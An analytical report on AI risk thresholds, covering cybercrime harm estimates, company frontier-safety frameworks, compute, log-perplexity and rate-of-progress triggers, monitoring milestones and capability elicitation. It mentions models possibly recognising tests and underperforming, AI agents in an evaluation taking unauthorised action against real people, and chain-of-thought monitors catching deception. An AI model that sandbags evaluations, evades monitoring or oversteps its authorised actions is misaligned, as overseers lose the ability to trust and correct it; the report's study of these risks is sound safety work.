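Anterola and colleagues did this exercise for a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which the authors treat as a lower bound.

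They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for passwords accounts for $80 billion, from 80 million attempts with a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success. They then assumed that AI would add 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of the added attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 10 percent more attempts with a 60 percent success rate, adding $12 billion. The 60 percent comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs.

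With public access, the total added harm is $67.9 billion a year. The authors also estimated it for other kinds of release.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range for a baseline of $100bn to $1tn |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8bn | $27.2bn to $271.6bn |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9bn | $13.6bn to $135.8bn |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3bn | $7.9bn to $78.7bn |
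| Vetted customers | $0.32bn | $0.06bn to $0.63bn |
| Company staff only | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the statutory $1 billion. They conclude that, for the most advanced models, the risk from public access is well above an acceptable level even with ordinary safety filters, and that only internal use is clearly below it. Access for vetted customers might be acceptable, but independent auditors would have to confirm that the safeguards reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent (1/67.9) of that from public access.

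The numbers are meant as an illustration. The figures for the ten kinds of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and the release multipliers have no source. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from less skilled criminals, about $18 billion would remain.

The calculation may also miss some of the harm, because it counts only the extra attacks and assumes that existing criminals don't become more successful. If the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts also rose from 10 to 12 percent, that would add another $16 billion in harm.

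The $1 billion benchmark also fits the calculation poorly. California's figure applies to a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of crimes, most of them small. The paper acknowledges this and uses $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. As a limit on expected annual harm, $1 billion is very loose, since it allows the equivalent of one catastrophe a year as California law defines it.

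A bigger problem for setting a threshold is that the added harm is far above $1 billion at every ability level the calculation covers. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it through phishing and other crimes that need little skill. The calculation therefore can't identify the ability level at which public release becomes intolerable.

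The paper instead bases its lowest trigger on a visible jump in ability. No model before 2026 had completed the whole simulated attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview in 6. The paper proposes requiring a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, and says this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It also suggests higher triggers for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets.

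To make the lowest trigger checkable, they fix the software, the number of runs and the amount of text the model may process, which is 100 million tokens (word fragments). The trigger is met when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the exact interval they specify, a single success in any number of runs meets the trigger.

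Flagging a model after a single successful attack is sensible if missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a safe one, but ten runs may be too few. A model that completes the attack 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of being flagged in ten independent runs. For a model that completes it 5 percent of the time, the chance is only 40 percent, and evaluators would need 59 runs to raise it to 95 percent.

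### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, but stop before calculating the harm. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and avoiding detection. The chances of success at each stage multiply, as in the detection chain. If attackers have several routes through a stage, only one needs to work.

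Language models mostly help with information, so the authors expect the physical stages of an attack, and those that need laboratory experience, to limit the danger for now. They also warn that better design tools and automated laboratories are eroding these barriers. The barriers keep the overall chance of success low, but better information still raises it. If a model quadrupled the chance of getting through the planning stage and changed nothing else, the chance of a successful attack would quadruple too. For an attack that could kill millions, even a small absolute increase might exceed the tolerance.

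The main obstacle to setting a numerical threshold is the lack of data to check it against. Investigators can count cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can test experts' estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of casualties against outcomes.

None of the available tests fills the gap. Models have reached the ceiling on written questions about planning an attack. The best models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22 percent for human experts, but the test covers only one part of the process. Anthropic's trials, in which people work through a task with a model's help, come closest to covering the whole process, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot replicate them.

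Even those trials are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. The newer model may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

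They therefore describe only what a future trigger should look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer simulation would combine these estimates and their uncertainty. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset increase, such as a doubling in the chance of a successful attack, and if the help came mainly at the physical and hands-on stages. Nobody has yet collected these estimates. Because the proposal concerns mass-casualty attacks, it could also miss a model that crosses the statutory line of 50 deaths.

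### How three companies word the same danger

Biology is the easiest field for comparing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because all three have a threshold for it. The table shows each company's lowest biology threshold, from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's April 2026 framework.

| Company | Who gets help | What the help leads to | How large the effect must be |
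|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift level 1") | People with low to medium resources | Harm in a set of reference scenarios | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Anthropic ("Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production") | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining weapons, and using them | "Significantly help", with serious potential for catastrophic damage |

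A model that helps novices make a small amount of a known agent, but doesn't help them release it, would cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat. It probably wouldn't cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with using the weapon and the potential for a catastrophe. Whether it would cross Google DeepMind's depends on how many people would try and how much harm would follow.

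A different model might help only trained biologists with a modest budget. If that help added enough expected harm, the model would cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not the other two, which concern people with less expertise.

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having reached its threshold, and Anthropic has provisionally done the same for its models since Claude Opus 4. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less capable or Google DeepMind's threshold was higher.

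The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's 2026 policy has no threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in that field and introduced a trusted-access programme for it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the same simulated attack, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI's higher level, Critical, has no equivalent at the other two companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach it. Although OpenAI had said it was rewriting its framework, it applied the level again in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

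Vague wording lowers detection even when the test works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that novices succeed 1 percent of the time without AI and that society cannot tolerate a doubling of this rate. Ten unsafe models raise it to 2, 3, 4, and so on up to 11 percent. A reader who takes "significant help" to mean at least a threefold increase flags nine of them, while one who takes it to mean at least a tenfold increase flags two. The detection rate falls from 90 to 20 percent with the same test results. A company that would lose money by delaying a release has a reason to prefer the second reading.

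Anthropic has met this problem with its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company acknowledges that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold in the table. Anthropic also has a higher threshold for novel weapons more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The company wrote that, taken at face value, the wording of this higher threshold would mean that many models already give significant help of this kind. It considered that reading too literal, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. The company may have been right that a literal reading would cause false alarms, but it chose between the readings after it had the results.

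*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises the industry's cyber thresholds for having little connection to specific threats or evidence. It proposes linking the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, a model that updates its probability estimates as new evidence arrives. One of the more specific thresholds it lists, from the AI company Magic, includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown software flaws. Evaluators could still disagree about how to measure that cost, but they would have a specific number to test against.

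Anthropic leaves out such details because, it argues, AI is changing too quickly to specify the deciding tests far in advance. A developer could keep some flexibility by setting the numbers before it tests each model and revising them only between models. Koessler and colleagues expect limits set in advance to discourage companies from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable, but they recognise that a company might instead produce a lower risk estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack without seeing the whole calculation.

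### Which baseline to compare with

A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what would happen without it. Koessler and colleagues favour this measure for dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, provided the limit is an absolute amount rather than a percentage, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. They leave open whether the comparison should be with a world without AI or with one that already contains competitors' models.

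Comparing each model with those already available can let the tolerated risk keep rising. Suppose a standard allows each new model to add up to $1 billion a year to the existing expected harm. Twenty releases could each add $0.9 billion without breaking the rule, for a total increase of $18 billion a year. If the $1 billion limit applied instead to the total increase over a world without AI, the second release would exceed it.

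Risk can also rise all at once. Two companies might be about to release equally capable models, either of which alone would add $5 billion of harm. If criminals need only one of them, each company can correctly say that its release adds no harm once the other's is available. If both use this argument, neither model is flagged and the $5 billion of harm still occurs. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models in this way could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

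Anderson-Samways and colleagues also object that relative limits let companies choose among uncertain baselines. In 2023 Anthropic tentatively considered setting its level 4 threshold where the risk of AI misuse in a field equalled the risk from other sources. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research that puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 a year. An equal risk from AI would be 100 times the highest risk tolerated in the other industries they surveyed.

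Developers have a serious reason for wanting to take competitors into account. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its 2023 policy ruled out lowering a safety level because of a competitor's release. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unless others do. The argument for considering competitors is strongest when one has released downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, because withholding a similar model then prevents little harm. It is weaker when the competitor's model is only expected or the competitor could still withdraw it.

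OpenAI combines both approaches. Its biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline, so a dangerous model can't seem harmless just because newer AI models are similar. But The Decoder reports that the company may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. Under this condition, OpenAI can't add to the overall risk, but it can accept however much risk its least careful competitor has already created.

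A standard could prevent that by requiring a fixed baseline for deciding whether to flag a model, and allowing competitors to be considered only in deciding how to respond. A developer that went ahead would have to acknowledge that the risk exceeded the original tolerance. But if the whole industry shares one limit and the first few companies use it up, a newcomer could unfairly be flagged mainly for harm that others caused. Companies have no obvious way to divide the allowance among themselves, which supports Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

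## Training compute, prediction error and rate of progress as triggers

Thresholds derived from particular harms cannot flag a model whose danger nobody listed. Better tests for biology or hacking don't help, because the failure comes at the first step of the detection chain. A standard can partly cover the gap by also including triggers based on a general measure of how powerful a model is or how quickly models are improving. A large jump would warn the developer before anyone knew which new abilities came with it.

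Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described one such surprise in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with stronger basic training, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. OpenAI noticed the change because it was already testing its models on these problems. A developer that hasn't thought to test for a dangerous ability might first learn of it from a user.

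### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before they start, from the planned model size and amount of data, so it can give a very early warning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, although it can argue that its model is an exception. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

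Neither line refers to any ability, and the computing needed for a given ability keeps changing. A common approximation for training compute is

6 × active parameters × tokens

where active parameters are the numbers a model uses to process each token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's line. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that it reported to be about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. The further training would have had to triple the total for R1 to reach the line.

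Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote an example from Anthropic's policy in which developers triple both their compute and what they get from each operation in a year. At that rate of efficiency gain, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1).

A compute threshold would also have missed the main change of 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of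 the acceleration.

Another gap is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, which the EU and California leave out of their totals even though they count later rounds of training. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can do much more when users let them run for longer, with no change in their training total. Anterola and colleagues note that newer models may make better use of this extra computing.

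A developer could also deliberately stay under a compute threshold by stopping training just below it or by training a small model on a larger model's answers. EU law counts the compute used to generate such synthetic data, but outsiders would find it hard to check the developer's figure.

Legislators can't solve these problems just by changing the compute threshold. They would need to raise it to exclude the ordinary models that growing budgets push above it, but lower it to catch the dangerous models that efficiency gains allow to stay below it.

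### Prediction error

Pachocki's post proposes log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token, as a shared measure. During pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over text the model was not trained on. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would score 0.92.

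Developers can calculate the score during pretraining, so they could stop before reaching a limit. Unlike compute, the score reflects efficiency gains in pretraining. The table gives Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models. It also gives the constant probability that would produce each score, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
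|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The last row is a forecast, which Pachocki bases on recent progress. He stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. The figures therefore justify caution around 0.7, but they can't show that 0.7 is the right limit. A threshold derived from harm is at least based on an outcome that people want to prevent.

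Pachocki lists several weaknesses of his measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score.

His remaining concern is that some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60 (0.06/0.16), but 60 percent if the floor is 0.66 (0.06/0.10). As models approach the floor, small improvements in the score could come with increasingly large jumps in ability, so equally spaced limits would become steadily looser.

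The most serious gap for a safety standard is that log-perplexity can miss progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. He also reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as having similar scores, yet GPT-5.5 was among the first models to complete the simulated attack on a corporate network. A limit based on log-perplexity alone would have treated the two models alike.

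Comparing companies is even harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 210. If its tokenizer, the program that divides the text, produces 300 tokens, the model scores 0.70 per token. If it produces 250 longer tokens with the same total error, the score is 0.84. A company could appear to stay above a limit of 0.7 by changing its tokenizer. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would prevent this, but it would not stop a company from leaving out training data that resembles the test text or moving some of the learning to a later stage.

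A change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may even distort OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data (text kept out of training). The test text is a snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

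Other developers have raised similar objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' scores not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Mowshowitz thinks the scores don't need to be comparable yet, because each company's trend is informative even if their scores differ. This is a fair defence of publishing the scores, but a common limit requires comparable ones.

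### Monitoring as the condition for going further

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, set by log-perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

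Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the approach in another OpenAI post on 30 November. They called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Because more capable models have become harder to monitor, they want the condition for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability.

This condition suits a general measure. A developer can block biological questions if it knows that a model can help with biological weapons, but if it knows only that the model is much more powerful, it needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on identifying the danger. A good monitor might detect a model deceiving its users or leaving its assigned task, whatever skill the model was using. But monitoring protects people only where somebody runs the monitor. A thief who had copied the weights could run the model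 without one, so a standard would still need security requirements.

The proposal also lacks the details that would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The monitoring milestone is equally unspecified. A standard could make it concrete by requiring a monitor to catch a stated share of misbehaviour planted by outside testers. By the earlier arithmetic, the monitor would have to catch 59 cases out of 59 to show a detection rate of at least 95 percent, and real misbehaviour might still be harder to spot than the planted kind.

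Pachocki considers the matter urgent because AI may soon speed up pretraining research. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances is conceivable as early as 2027 and doubts that monitoring would keep up. Log-perplexity would reflect those advances whether people or AI made them.

### Rate of progress

A rate-of-progress threshold is met when models improve much faster than they used to, whatever level they have reached. Companies use it for automated AI research, where models help to build their successors. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare defences, and people might understand the new models less well. Automated AI research on this scale has no precedent, so Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the expected harm. They instead looked for a minimum that the three main companies had already implicitly accepted.

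Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of it. OpenAI's highest threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose is a model that causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They test for it in three steps:

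1. Measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can absorb new ones as models master the old.
2. Fit a line to a company's past scores over a fixed period. Its slope, r₀, is the normal rate. If the period moved forward each year, it would absorb the acceleration and the threshold might never apply.
3. Divide the latest model's gain over an earlier frontier model from the same company by the time between their releases. The earlier model should be the most recent one released at least three months before. The company has crossed the threshold if the result is at least 5r₀.

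One test of this trigger used Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The normal rate, taken from two older Claude models, was 16.4. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

Anterola and colleagues argue that the companies' rules are more similar than they look. A year at twice the normal rate adds one extra year of normal progress, as do three months at five times the normal rate (4 × 0.25 = 1). But the rules catch different cases. A company that kept improving at twice the normal rate would gain an extra year of progress every year, and its ratio would never rise above 2, so the common minimum would allow this to continue indefinitely.

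The measure captures only past progress, as the paper acknowledges. Developers made the gain before the new model was available to help them, so progress may already be faster by the time anyone calculates the rate. The measure can also miss gradual change, because a company improving at its usual pace can still reach a dangerous level. And a company catching up with its rivals could set off a false alarm by improving quickly without doing anything new.

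A company could easily avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If a model gained 30 points in 134 days, its rate would be almost exactly five times normal, but holding it back for another 134 days would halve the measured rate. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date the model became available inside the company, which may require outside audits.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rate

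Anthropic's lower threshold has already produced a disagreement about measurement. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

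METR's wider assessment covered the months up to October. Using Anthropic's version of the index, METR found that progress was 1.9 times faster than before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we read that interval as a probability distribution, there is a roughly 40 percent chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Under a standard that required proof, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but someone who considered a miss 100 times worse than a false alarm would have acted long before the chance reached 40 percent.

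The interval also does not account for doubts about the method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes later acceleration look larger. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but considered this figure very uncertain too.

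The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. An outsider applying the three-step procedure to release dates could therefore miss the acceleration.

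Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a difficulty for this kind of threshold, because the evidence that a company is accelerating dangerously may help its competitors do the same.

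Zinner reports that Anthropic then told investors, in a filing dated 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this, and acting on a forecast is a sensible response to a backward-looking measure. But the public can't see the forecasts, so it has to trust Anthropic's judgement, and would have to do so again if the company decided it had not met a threshold.

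### What a crossing should trigger

Crossing a general threshold is usually better treated as a reason to test a model than as proof that it is unsafe. A false alarm then leads to only a few weeks of extra testing, so developers can set the threshold low and accept many of them. Justifying an industry-wide halt would take much stronger evidence than a measure that gives GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 similar scores. The EU's compute threshold mostly serves as a trigger for scrutiny, since crossing it requires developers to assess and reduce risk but does not ban the model.

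A general measure is used because the usual list may be incomplete, so the tests would have to go beyond that list. Testers would need time to look for things the new model can do that its predecessor could not. Pachocki also wants shared rules for challenging a model's safety case (the structured argument that it is acceptably safe) by the time a developer first uses the model.

Developers should always test for known dangers, even when a system stays below a general threshold. Combining the measures helps less than it might, because they sometimes miss unsafe systems for the same reason. For instance, a system's reasoning can improve with little extra training compute and no change in log-perplexity. A rise in benchmark scores is more likely to reveal that improvement.

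A general measure should trigger a stop by itself only when evaluations can't be relied on. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated as they improve, so a clean evaluation result may no longer be enough to clear a much more powerful model. A developer would then have good reason to stop at an agreed limit until monitoring improved, even if it had found no specific danger. For the stop to be credible, someone outside the company would have to confirm both the measurement and the improvement in monitoring.

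## Testing for the most a model can do

A jump in compute or benchmark scores can be a reason to examine a model more closely, but the developer still has to find out what the model can do. A dangerous-capability test should bring out roughly the most that a determined attacker could get from the model. If the test brings out less, a model that belongs above the threshold may score below it.

### The steps of a test

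Anterola and colleagues based their lowest cyber trigger on a simulated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute used it. Testing for other dangers follows much the same steps.

1. **Turn the threshold into tasks.** AISI built a model of a small company's network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. The AI model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.
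2. **Set a baseline.** AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Where the threshold concerns help given to a person, the baseline is a group of people who work without AI.
3. **Equip the model.** An attacker would give it tools, time and more than one chance. AISI allowed 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.
4. **Score the attempts.** Evaluators count the completed steps and then read the transcripts to see why attempts failed. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts for AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it found refusals and broken tools, which are problems with the test and say nothing about the model's ability.
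5. **Compare the result with a cut-off.** The developer then decides which safeguards apply. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Some tests, such as written biology questions, are easier than the real task, so they can only rule a danger out. To show that a danger is present, evaluators need a task close enough to the real one that success demonstrates the ability.

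AISI's simulated network does this for one type of target. Because Mythos Preview completed the attack, AISI concluded that it was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Failures are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, which involves industrial control equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching that equipment, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking such equipment.

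A developer that argues a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause harm needs an upper limit on its ability. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, calls this an inability argument. He says developers should set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail, then argue that the tasks that pose a real danger are harder still. He worries that their reports tend to drift into a general exploration of what a model can do, which doesn't establish a limit.

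Evaluators can also mistake a model's harmless behaviour for good judgement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents that operate phones into situations where the next tap could do damage, such as making an unauthorised payment. AutoGLM 9B and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided harm at similar rates, in 90.5 and 89.6 percent of cases respectively, but Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0 percent of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0 percent. In the other cases where AutoGLM avoided harm, it failed to do anything useful, so it could cause harm more often if it became better at using a phone.

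### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators may remove its safety filters, give it better tools, write clearer instructions or let it work for longer. Weak elicitation causes evaluators to miss unsafe models, because a model that fails a task for lack of time gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a larger token budget affects performance. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, had them summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

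| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

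The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a test with the usual limits would have badly understated what some models can do. The size of the limit alone would not have predicted which benchmarks were affected, since HealthBench had the smallest limit and its score hardly changed.

Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they didn't. Evaluators should choose the condition that matches the threat they are assessing. A hacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

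In cybersecurity, the usual token limits can completely hide a model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed the 32-step attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest cyber tasks a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

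Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so a test with a fixed limit will miss more of their ability with each generation. This adds to the lag that Bova and colleagues modelled between tests and systems. It can happen even when the test includes hard enough tasks, because the limit may stop the model before it finishes them.

If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, that score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues check this by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half of it:

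rate of improvement = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the expected gain from using ten times as many tokens if the score kept rising at the same rate. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, remaining growth was above this threshold for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so their scores could not support an inability argument. METR (2026) takes a similar view of measurement in general. It accepts a raw score when extra spending hardly changes the score, and otherwise asks for a measure that includes spending.

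A standard could count a failure as evidence of safety only once the score has levelled off. This would improve on a fixed limit but would not be a guarantee, because a score can also level off when a tool is faulty or the model loses track of its earlier work.

How far to raise the limit depends partly on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues note that tests with low limits indicate what people with few resources could do, while tests with high limits indicate what well-funded groups could do. As tokens get cheaper, people with few resources can afford what only well-funded groups could before.

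Strong elicitation also makes testing more dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its tests. Evaluators who try to elicit a model's full ability therefore need containment that would hold if they succeeded.

### Repeated attempts

Most abilities are unreliable at first, so the number of attempts matters as much as their length. Suppose a model completes an attack 30 percent of the time and the developer flags it if any attempt succeeds. The developer would then flag the model 66 percent of the time with three independent attempts (1 − 0.7³) and 97 percent with ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

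| True success rate | Caught with 3 attempts | With 10 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | Over 99% |

Three failures in a row are therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do a task. At 95 percent confidence, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent, and ten failures with a rate of up to 26 percent.

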